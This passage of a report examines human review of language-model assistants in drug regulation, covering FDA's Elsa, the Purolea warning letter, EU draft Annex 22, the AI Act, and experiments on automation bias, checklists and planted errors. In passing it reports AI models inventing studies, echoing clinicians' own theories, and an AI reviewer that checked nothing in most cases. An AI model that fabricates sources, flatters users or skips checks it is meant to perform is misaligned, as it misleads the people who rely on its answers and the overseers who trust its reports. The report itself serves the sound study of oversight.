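The first two steps could also help with regulatory questions. An assistant that always asked whether a tablet was delayed-release would avoid one of the errors in the coating example. Stored replies let an expert check an answer once before many people use it, but someone has to withdraw the reply when the rules change.

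The confidence score is less reassuring because Abedu and colleagues don't report how often answers with each score are right. They expect users to trust an answer scored 95% and not to rely on one scored 50%, but a wrong answer could still score well if it drew on similar text from a reliable source.

Experts found errors of this kind during development. When the assistant searched approved websites by a drug's generic name, it sometimes returned details of another manufacturer's version, which can have different inactive ingredients and strengths. It also missed some brand names and side effects. The experts could spot these errors because they knew the products, and the company will need people with that knowledge whenever it changes the system.

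The answers go directly to the user, so in this respect the assistant replaces reviewers instead of supporting them. It escalates only one type of case, in which a user seems to describe a side effect and software records it for staff to review. Abedu and colleagues considered it impractical for people to read every conversation, so staff may never learn of a side effect that the software misses. They report no figures on the assistant's accuracy, on staffing or on anyone's skills.

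### What quality staff want from an assistant

*It’s not the AI,… it’s the way you use it* (Mayer-Negm, 2025) reports interviews with six senior quality professionals at five drug companies, conducted between March and May 2025. The interviews covered deviations (departures from approved procedures) and the corrective and preventive actions that follow. This is closer to the work of a quality unit than to choosing a filing category, but it also involves deciding whether a written account is good enough.

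All six interviewees wanted people to supervise the assistant, especially when it helped to find the cause of a problem. Companies were using language models for documentation and to look for early signs of trends, but the interviewees did not think a model could determine causes or corrective actions by itself. They saw more promise in using it as a devil's advocate to suggest explanations that staff have overlooked or find awkward to raise.

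For that to work, an investigator should probably ask the model for alternatives before describing her own theory. Otherwise the model may repeat her theory, as happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

The interviewees also said that investigations were often rushed and that staff were too ready to blame "human error". Poor checking therefore predates assistants, and a company comparing its staff with an assistant should not assume that the staff investigate thoroughly. But people already hurrying to close cases may also be quick to accept a well-written draft.

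Mayer-Negm recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as writing up minor deviations. This limits the harm an error can do, but a company might want to leave some of those tasks to trainees for practice.

Six interviewees are too few to represent an industry. Mayer-Negm chose them partly for their experience with AI or digital tools, and senior quality staff have an interest in the view that quality staff are necessary. She heads quality operations at a Boehringer Ingelheim company in Vienna, although she did the study independently of her employer. The interviews show what some experienced people wanted in 2025, before the latest models, but not whether their companies' arrangements worked.

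### Staffing in companies

Novo Nordisk's plan to hire fewer writers is still the clearest example of a drug company needing fewer people because of a language model, and it concerns drafting. General layoff counts don't show whether the same is happening in regulatory affairs. BioSpace's *August biopharma layoffs impact just over 500, down 90% year over year* (2026) counted 526 affected employees at 12 companies but didn't count regulatory staff separately. The 90% fall mostly reflects CSL's August 2025 restructuring, which affected an estimated 4,350 people.

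Pfizer announced another $2.5 billion in savings that month, largely through technology and simplification in its commercial, research and manufacturing operations. It did not say how many jobs it would cut. Even a detailed figure might not reflect an assistant's effect on staffing, because a company can reduce its staff without layoffs by not replacing people who retire.

### Learning more from tools already in use

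Watching a tool in use can show that a type of failure happens, as the reports of invented studies did. It can also show what people use the tool for, which a laboratory experiment can't. Measuring the tool's effect on accuracy or skill requires knowing what would have happened without it.

FDA made this difficult by launching Elsa in all its centres at once. If it had started with some divisions, it could have tested reviewers without Elsa in both groups, before the launch and a year later. The estimated effect would be

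(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

where *A* is the average score in divisions with Elsa, *B* is the average in divisions without it, and the numbers stand for the first and second test. Suppose scores fell from 78% to 73% with Elsa and from 78% to 75% without it. Retirements and other changes that affected both groups would explain three points of the fall, and Elsa might explain the other two. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so FDA would do best to choose the first divisions at random.

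FDA could still do something similar with new features, for example by connecting HALO to Elsa in some divisions before others. Independent experts could use the records of which data Elsa used to check a sample of its answers, work out what each answer should have been, and trace the wrong ones through to the final documents. That would show how many errors reviewers caught in real work. FDA would need to be quick, because Elsa went from version 1.0 to 4.0 in eleven months, and a study of one version may be out of date by the time it is published.

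## What the rules require of human review, and the first enforcement case

FDA has only promised that experts check its own assistant's work, whereas drug manufacturers have a legal duty to check what their AI tools produce. A manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's quality, even if a language model wrote it. In April 2026, FDA enforced this duty against a company that had left writing such documents to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

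FDA's earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). This letter appears to be the first about using AI to make drugs.

### The letter to Purolea

FDA sent *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. During an inspection in October 2025, the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make a batch.

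FDA objected that nobody had reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with CGMP. It called this a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c).

FDA also objected that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation. Process validation means collecting evidence that a process reliably produces drugs that meet their specifications. FDA said 21 CFR 211.100 required this before distribution. When the investigators raised the violation, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

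The firm had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

### The two provisions

Neither provision mentions AI. The first, in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting "all procedures or specifications" that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The word "all" means a company can't have its quality unit check only a sample of these documents, or only those that an assistant flags as uncertain.

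The second provision requires written procedures for production and process control, designed to ensure that the drug has the quality it is supposed to have. FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations* adds that the departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, and that the quality unit must then review and approve them. Staff must follow the procedures, document each step as they perform it, and record and justify any deviation.

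The word "validation" doesn't appear in 211.100. FDA derives the duty to validate from the requirement that procedures be designed to assure quality. An assistant that retrieved only this section could quote it accurately and still leave out process validation, and a reviewer who checked the quotation against the section would find nothing wrong.

These provisions cover only part of the coating question. If the firm moves its coating step to a second factory, the quality unit has to approve the new coating procedure and any new tablet specification. The choice between a CBE-30 and a prior approval supplement is neither a procedure nor a specification, and FDA's demand in the letter concerns CGMP activities. A company that let an assistant choose the filing without review would probably not violate 211.22(c), although it would still be responsible for a wrong filing.

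### Why checking the documents might not have helped

The missing validation was an omission error. Even if every sentence in the agents' procedures was correct, a reviewer could check them all against their sources, approve them, and still let the firm ship drugs from a process that nobody had validated.

FDA's demand ensures that a reviewer sees every document, but she may still miss what is wrong with it. If she reads only the documents, she may almost never notice a requirement that is missing from all of them.

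One can read FDA's demand more broadly. The agency wants the firm to make sure the documents are "actually compliant with CGMP", and under 211.100 the procedures must include everything its part of the regulations requires. To judge that, a reviewer has to start from the regulations and check whether the documents leave anything out. This would probably have revealed the problem, but only to someone who knew how FDA interprets 211.100, so Purolea's owner could have signed every page without noticing it.

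FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation before seeking to resolve its compliance status. An audit is better suited to finding omissions because the auditor works from what CGMP requires and can notice a missing activity even if no document mentions it.

### How much the case proves

The letter gives little information about the AI. FDA blacked out details of the agents and published none of the questions the firm asked them. If the firm asked only for a cleaning procedure, for example, an agent that wrote a good one did what the firm asked. The firm itself claimed, as an excuse, that the agent never mentioned validation. FDA didn't identify an error in any particular document the agents wrote.

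The firm had many problems unrelated to AI. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released drugs without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers were reliable. It sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. A company that works like this might well have skipped process validation even without AI, so the case is weak evidence of how an assistant would affect a large company with an experienced quality unit.

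Lawyers have disagreed more about what caused the problems than about the law. In BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, the attorney James Boiani describes the warning letter as a traditional enforcement action, but says the problems came from the "replacement of people with software". The letter supports the first claim better than the second. It doesn't mention any expert who used to do this work, so the firm may never have employed one. This also isn't a case of deskilling, since nothing suggests that anyone at Purolea once knew about process validation and forgot it.

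The case shows that an omission by an assistant can plausibly go unnoticed until an inspector arrives, and that FDA won't accept the omission as an excuse.

### How much review, and by whom

In the letter, FDA asked for an "authorized" reviewer. Michael Davis, then the acting director of its drug centre, later asked for an "expert" reviewer, who must approve the output before anyone acts on it. He also said FDA will treat using AI in place of expert judgement as a CGMP violation. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article by lawyers at Boiani's firm, reports his remarks and notes that FDA still hasn't said how much review is enough.

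The article discusses a standard that would let people review less as a tool proved more reliable. Companies would save more time, and the earlier calculation about reviewers who change right answers to wrong ones gives the standard some support. But until FDA accepts such a standard, a quality unit that reviews less takes a legal risk.

Davis's word "expert" has some basis in 21 CFR 211.25, a binding rule that FDA did not cite against Purolea. It requires everyone engaged in making a drug to have the education, training and experience to do their job, and the regulations count quality control as part of making it. Training in CGMP must continue often enough to keep staff familiar with the requirements that apply to them. The remaining duty, as given in FindLaw's *Personnel qualifications*, is to have "an adequate number of qualified personnel" to perform and supervise the work.

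FDA enforces the training requirement. *When Training Falls Short* lists several warning letters from 2025, including one to Rite-Kem, whose quality unit had not ensured that employees were adequately trained. An inspector could use the same rule against a company whose reviewers approve an assistant's procedures without understanding them. But a reviewer whose training records include a course on process validation might still miss that a procedure leaves it out.

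### What European regulators tell their own staff

CGMP binds manufacturers, so it doesn't cover FDA staff when they use Elsa. The closest equivalent for EU regulators is the European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024), which makes non-binding recommendations to medicines authorities and their staff. It doesn't apply to companies.

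The agency tells staff to avoid automation bias and to review all output, more thoroughly where an error could do more harm. A reviewer could spend a minute on a meeting summary and a day on an answer about a new active substance. This is more practical than treating all output alike, but the person deciding how much to check has to recognise which questions are risky, and a site move can look routine if nobody asks about the thicker coat.

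The agency's recommended checks mostly concern the text. It advises staff to ask the model for its sources and, when it summarises a document, for exact quotations that they can look up. These steps would expose an invented citation, but not a genuine passage that applies to another type of tablet. The agency also suggests asking the model to confirm its own answer. That might catch a simple error, but if the model failed to retrieve the exceptions the first time, there is no obvious reason why checking the same passages again would reveal them.

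A better warning in the principles is that regulators often deal with substances and questions too recent to be in a model's training data, so the model may have no relevant information.

Even these recommendations say only that authorities may consider whether to make training mandatory. The suggested training covers how to use language models, such as how to write prompts, not medicines law. There seems to be no revised version, but the European Medicines Agency has since launched an AI literacy campaign for its staff that builds on the principles.

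### Europe's draft for manufacturers

The EU is also writing rules for AI in drug factories. *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, prepared with PIC/S, an organisation of medicines inspectorates. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, explains that the binding duties are in EU legislation, not in the guide.

The draft says companies should not use language models in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, people with "adequate qualification and training" should always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

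On a strict reading, the European draft goes further than FDA does. FDA would let Purolea's agents write a specification if the quality unit then cleared it. If writing a specification has a direct impact on product quality, the European draft would rule out using a language model for it, however carefully a person reviewed the result. But a company could argue that the impact is indirect because a person approves the document first, and the draft doesn't settle this.

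Some of its most useful clauses apply to older kinds of AI, such as a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject" and always gives the same output for the same input. A company that tests such a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records and, for critical processes, may need to review every output.

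Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must know how well that process performs. For a regulatory assistant, the company would have to test its experts before introducing the assistant, then compare the assistant's performance with theirs, which the published accuracy tests don't do.

For language models in non-critical uses, the draft says only that companies may consider these principles where applicable. It therefore calls for monitoring the people who check a tablet-inspection machine, but makes this optional for those who check an assistant's written answers, which are probably harder to check.

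Monitoring reviewers also has limits if they see only one answer at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a company whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation from procedure. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products and gave lower ratings when words like "sterile" were missing, but this site did packaging.

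Nobody noticed because the problem shows up only across many ratings. If 15% of a site's deviations are really high-risk (an invented figure), a single low rating is unremarkable, but the chance of seeing no high-risk case among 30 independent deviations is 0.85³⁰, or less than 1%. Bhandari's account comes from a consultant describing his own client, but the same thing could happen with regulatory answers. A reviewer might accept one answer that a site move can be filed in an annual report, and see a pattern of such answers only in a list from the past year.

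The ban on language models in critical uses may not last. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology.

At a workshop in the summer of 2026, the European Medicines Agency asked experts how much human oversight companies would still need if software guardrails could catch a model's errors. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for language models whatever the safeguards (*Good manufacturing practice*). The agency had hoped the annex would be final by the end of 2026, but it was still a draft on 4 November.

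### The joint principles on drug development

In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for AI in drug development, with headings such as "human-centric by design", "risk-based approach" and "multidisciplinary expertise". FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes them as principles that industry "can consider", and Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal news article, confirms that they aren't binding law.

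The principles cover a drug's whole life, from research through manufacturing to safety monitoring. They fit an assistant that looks up filing categories poorly, because they mainly concern developing drugs rather than finding out what the law requires. A company could follow all ten and still have to decide who reviews the assistant's answers and how long they spend on them.

### Whether Article 14 of the AI Act applies

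Article 14 of the EU AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, is binding and covers human oversight in more detail than any of the other texts. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

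But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary regulatory assistant probably isn't one. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

The first way for an AI system to count as high-risk is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. That list covers medical devices but not medicines. Software that answers questions about medicines law is not a medical device just because a drug company uses it.

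The second is to have one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The closest entry covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law. A regulatory assistant does much the same work, but neither a drug company nor a medicines regulator is a judicial authority. An AI system that evaluated the performance of the assistant's human reviewers could be high-risk under the entry on employment, even though the assistant itself was not.

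The Act's lighter duties may still apply, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. IntuitionLabs, citing the Commission's service desk, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The delay does not affect a company whose assistant is outside both lists.

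### Signatures, time and skill

The table compares what each text requires of the people who review.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Binding? | Competence | Time to review | Keeping skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) and 211.100 | Drug manufacturers under US law | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 21 CFR 211.25 | Drug manufacturers under US law | Yes | Education, training and experience | Only through an "adequate number" of staff | Continuing CGMP training |
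| European Medicines Agency's principles | EU medicines regulators | No | Optional training in using the tools | More scrutiny for riskier uses | Not mentioned |
| Draft Annex 22, for language models | Drug manufacturers under EU rules | No, a draft of guidance | Qualification and training | Not mentioned | Optional monitoring of reviewers |
| Joint principles | Drug developers | No | Expertise from several fields | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
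| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Yes, from the postponed dates | Competence, training and authority | Perhaps through "necessary support" | Not mentioned |

None of the rules sets a minimum time for review. A reviewer who clears 80 documents in a 40-hour week spends an average of half an hour on each, but the record of her approval would look the same if she had spent a day on each. A fixed minimum would be a crude remedy, since some documents need only a few minutes and people can let the time pass without reading. But if a company reports only the number of approved documents, an inspector cannot tell careful reviews from quick ones.

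None of these rules requires a company to test how well its reviewers work without the assistant. The closest is the duty in 211.25 to keep staff familiar with CGMP, which demands more than a signature. But it was written for people who use the requirements in their daily work, and a yearly course may not replace the practice they lose when an assistant drafts every procedure. Bainbridge made the same objection to classroom training for plant operators.

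AccComp's experience suggests that a company can meet a requirement for a responsible person's signature on every document even when nobody there understands the work. FDA could use the "adequate number" rule to question a department's cut from six reviewers to two, but the regulation gives no ratio, and every document would still be approved.

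## Oversight arrangements and the evidence that they work

A reviewer can satisfy most of these rules by reading an assistant's answer and signing it. Companies have to work out for themselves how to help her notice wrong answers, give her enough time and maintain her skills. Researchers have tested some arrangements in experiments, mostly with lay people or physicians. Other arrangements come from aviation and airport security. There seems to be no published trial of any of them on drug-regulatory questions.

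### Answering before the assistant does

The physicians in the CORA experiment chose an answer before they saw the assistant's. Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to look closely at one that differs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

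| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI's mistakes resembled omissions. Although the ingredient with the most carbohydrate was in the picture, the AI overlooked it and suggested replacing another. About half of the people working without the AI found that ingredient, but hardly anyone who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did. The three designs that slowed people down closed a little under half of this gap.

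The three designs did not raise accuracy overall. When the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with these designs, based on the averages, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. The designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than a pause. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which makes user satisfaction a poor basis for choosing a design.

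Writing their own analysis before seeing the AI's did not help clinicians in the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues. Those who did so scored 3 points lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first, though this difference could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer after excluding six people who didn't always follow the instructions, some of whom had pasted in the case without their own answers.

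The two studies may not conflict, because Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit only when the AI was wrong, and the AI in the diagnostic trial was usually right. That AI also tended to copy the clinician's ideas when it saw them, so a regulatory department should hide the reviewer's first answer from the assistant.

For the coating question, the reviewer's first answer could be one line giving a filing category and a reason. Writing it takes a few minutes and uses what she already knows, but doesn't teach her anything new. The arrangement is failing if reviewers leave the line blank or write "CBE-30" every time. If they take it seriously, their first answers also show the department how well they perform unaided, with little extra work.

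### Showing the evidence before the answer

An assistant could instead show the passages that favour each filing category and hold back its recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a similar display on 302 lay people, who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. A model measured how strongly each feature *x* of the house, such as its age, supported each price *h*:

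weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

The weight is positive if the feature is more common among houses in that price range than among other houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but not the prediction.

People who saw only the evidence agreed with the model's wrong predictions 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for people who saw the prediction. But they also disagreed with right predictions more often (24.4% compared with 17.8%). Both groups took about the same time. A third group saw the evidence for the model's prediction without learning which price it supported. This seems to confuse people, as the group disagreed with 41% of right predictions.

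Half of the model's predictions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured the evidence display. If *e* is again the share of wrong answers, hiding the recommendation reduces the wrong answers that reviewers accept by 0.206*e* of all answers, and increases the right answers they reject by 0.066(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *e* is about 24%. With an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers of 1,000 answers would accept about 21 fewer wrong ones and reject about 59 more right ones. The display would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This assumes people would behave the same way with a better model, which they might not.

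That ratio of harms is plausible for a delayed-release tablet or a sterile product, so a department could use the display only for high-risk questions. The display would fail if the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured the wrong price, and everyone in the evidence group chose it. The department could detect such failures by having another expert settle disagreements between the reviewer and the assistant, and by counting how often the assistant was right.

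### Checking each claim against its source

A reviewer can also split an answer into claims and look up each one. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) built software that does part of this for questions about research papers. It splits the papers and the answer into short claims and matches them. A panel then shows which relevant claims from the papers the answer includes and which it leaves out. Each question takes about 90 seconds. When 26 researchers tried it, they trusted the answers less but didn't edit their texts any differently, which suggests that warnings don't help much if acting on them is tedious.

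Making answers easier to check can also make people more inclined to believe them. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts an answer relies on. In a test with 63 students, highlights cut the time needed to judge an answer by nearly a quarter, but also made the students more inclined to believe it. The citations in the CORA experiment similarly swayed physicians.

Software can't yet fully replace human reviewers. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, two automatic checkers examined the same 2,000 claims. One classed 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were classed as unsupported by both. A department that sent reviewers only the flagged claims would give them very different workloads depending on which checker it used.

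A reviewer may have reason to check an AI assistant's reassurances, such as "no exception applies", before its warnings. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models looked for security flaws in code using notes, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed misled the models more than false alarms that one was missing. Having one model first verify each note in a separate request raised its accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. People may respond differently from models.

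For each claim, the reviewer should check that the passage supports it and that the passage applies to this tablet. If an answer contains six claims and each takes ten minutes, the check takes an hour. A colleague can find out whether reviewers are doing the check by repeating it on a few approved answers.

### Requirement lists for omissions

Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI models and commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

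Adding different models found more errors, but running the same model again did not. A department that wants a second automatic check should therefore use a different model. This would still leave omissions and a lot to read, since the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked how many of those comments were justified.

A requirement list starts from what the rules demand. Experts write it for a type of question without looking at the assistant's answers. For a site move, it could ask for:

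- the dosage form, and whether the formulation changes how fast or how fully the body gets the drug
- everything that changes along with the address, including equipment, settings, coat and specifications
- the date and result of FDA's last inspection of the new factory for this type of operation
- the last time that factory performed the operation
- any approved protocol or list of established conditions for the product
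- the filing category for each change, and the most restrictive of them.

If the list goes to someone who knows the process, the second item would prompt them to mention the thicker coat. At Purolea, including the process validation report on the list would have revealed that there was none.

No trial seems to have tested such checklists on regulatory answers, but a small pilot by Liu and Gao suggests a risk. A model correctly judged ten of 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions without a checklist, and only five or six with one, because it called more code safe after working through the list. A reviewer who has ticked every item could likewise stop thinking about whether the answer is right.

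Checklist items that require a date, a document or a measurement are harder to tick without looking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

A list for one type of question might take an expert half a day to write, and someone has to update it when guidance changes. The department will notice a gap when FDA or a colleague raises a requirement that isn't on the list. The department should then add the requirement and recheck earlier answers to that type of question.

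### Sorting questions, limiting reviews and asking a specialist

These checks take too long to apply fully to every question. A department can choose which questions to check fully using facts it knows before the assistant answers, such as whether the product is sterile or whether several things change at once. That seems safer than relying on the assistant's stated confidence, which can be high when it is wrong.

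Some low-risk answers still need a full review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated American food-benefit offices and compared two ways of finding payment errors. When staff reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached their target, depending on how well the AI detected errors. When staff also reviewed some of the other cases, 25 to 27 did. The same reasoning applies to regulatory questions, but the numbers come from a simulation of different work. If a full review of a random sample finds serious errors among low-risk answers, the rule for sorting answers by risk is too loose.

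Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system gave better signals about which results were wrong.

Limits on reviews per day address tiredness and haste. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, notes that people often get worse at watching for rare targets within 30 minutes. One study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reading guidance is more varied than watching X-ray images, so these times don't apply to it. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives better support for limits, because time pressure made experts rely more on the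 AI, but it doesn't show how many answers are too many. A department could check whether its reviewers catch fewer errors late in the day. The limit delays answers, and managers are probably ignoring it if the queue never grows but the average time per answer keeps shrinking.

Difficult questions can go to a specialist, but the assistant can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. A good assistant's long run of right answers builds trust in a similar way.

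It therefore makes sense to send the specialist the facts and the question but not the assistant's answer. She then has to work out the answer herself, which may take hours. If she always agrees with the reviewer, the department is probably escalating the wrong questions.

### Practising and testing without the assistant

Aviation is the best-known precedent for scheduled practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and it addressed the subject again in 2017. No one seems to have properly measured the effect of this advice. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand and lacked a sufficient process for assessing their manual skills. The precedent shows that a safety-conscious industry thought practice was necessary,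 but it does not establish how much practice is enough.

It may also have concentrated on the wrong skill. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation than with hand-flying. Similarly, a reviewer who practises looking up the default category would not be practising the harder part of the job, which is finding out what the question omitted.

In scheduled unaided work, a reviewer answers some real questions using only the guidance, then compares her answers with the assistant's. This takes more time, and a small share of such work might not protect skills. If AI caused the decline among the Polish endoscopists, doing almost half of their examinations without AI did not prevent it.

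Periodic tests can show whether practice is working, provided that reviewers take the first one before they get the assistant and that the questions stay equally difficult. Testing preserves a skill only if the department acts on the results.

Of the arrangements for protecting skill, having novices learn without the assistant has the strongest experimental support, from studies of pupils and programmers. But they do not show how many months a regulatory associate should wait before using the assistant. A tool that gives hints might let her start sooner, since such a tool did the Turkish pupils no measurable harm.

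This arrangement slows the novice's work and requires regular feedback from a senior colleague. A supervised test is the best way to notice if it is failing, because novices may secretly use a chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, a third of the participants who were supposed to work unaided did use one.

### Planting wrong answers

Reviewers' corrections don't show how many errors they miss. Airports measure how often luggage screeners miss threats by adding stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. The system records whether the screener notices the added image and immediately tells her the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies similarly measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both software and people.

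Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so their scores overstated how well they detect real threats.

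An expert could plant errors in a regulatory assistant's answers, for example by changing "prior approval" to "CBE-30" for a delayed-release tablet or deleting the sentence about the thicker coat. She would keep a list of the altered answers and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. Bainbridge saw a risk that people would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail on purpose. Telling reviewers that the department plants errors, and revealing each one afterwards, should reduce that risk.

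Planted errors must also be realistic. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. The assistant's own past mistakes are probably the best material. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to find that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and he had to delete text from the papers to make the errors harder to find.

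Planting errors may make reviewers more alert, because people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. In an extreme example from an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases when told that 2% of drafts contained an error. A team's score on planted errors therefore measures how reviewers perform when they know that someone is testing them. The airport data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate, which a department needs to know how many correct answers its reviewers spoil.

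### How many planted errors a small team needs

Suppose a team catches 26 of 40 planted errors in a quarter, a detection rate of 65%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives an interval of about 50% to 78%. If the team catches 22 of 40 in the next quarter, or 55%, the interval is about 40% to 69%. The two intervals overlap so much that the ten-point fall could easily be due to chance. Pooling quarters narrows the interval. The last column below gives the chance that an ordinary significance test would detect a real fall from 65% to 55% between two periods of the same length.

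| Length of each period | Planted errors in each | 95% interval around 65% | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 40 | 50% to 78% | 15% |
| 2 quarters | 80 | 54% to 75% | 25% |
| 4 quarters | 160 | 57% to 72% | 45% |
| 8 quarters | 320 | 60% to 70% | 74% |

Even with a full year on each side, the team would miss the fall more than half the time. Pooling also delays the result and may mix different versions of the assistant. The calculation assumes that the 40 errors are independent and equally difficult, which is not quite true if the same few people review them all.

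Judging individuals takes far more data, as Hofer and Schwaninger warned in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 to 189 planted images per screener, depending on the half-year. The number rose as screeners got better, because their scores became too similar to tell apart. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable for decisions that affect someone's job, took 357 to 728 images.

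If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A reviewer who sees 20 planted errors a year gets about a fifth as many test cases as the 93 images, so *k* is about 0.22 and the reliability is only about 0.33. Reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, but a department shouldn't rank its staff on so few errors.

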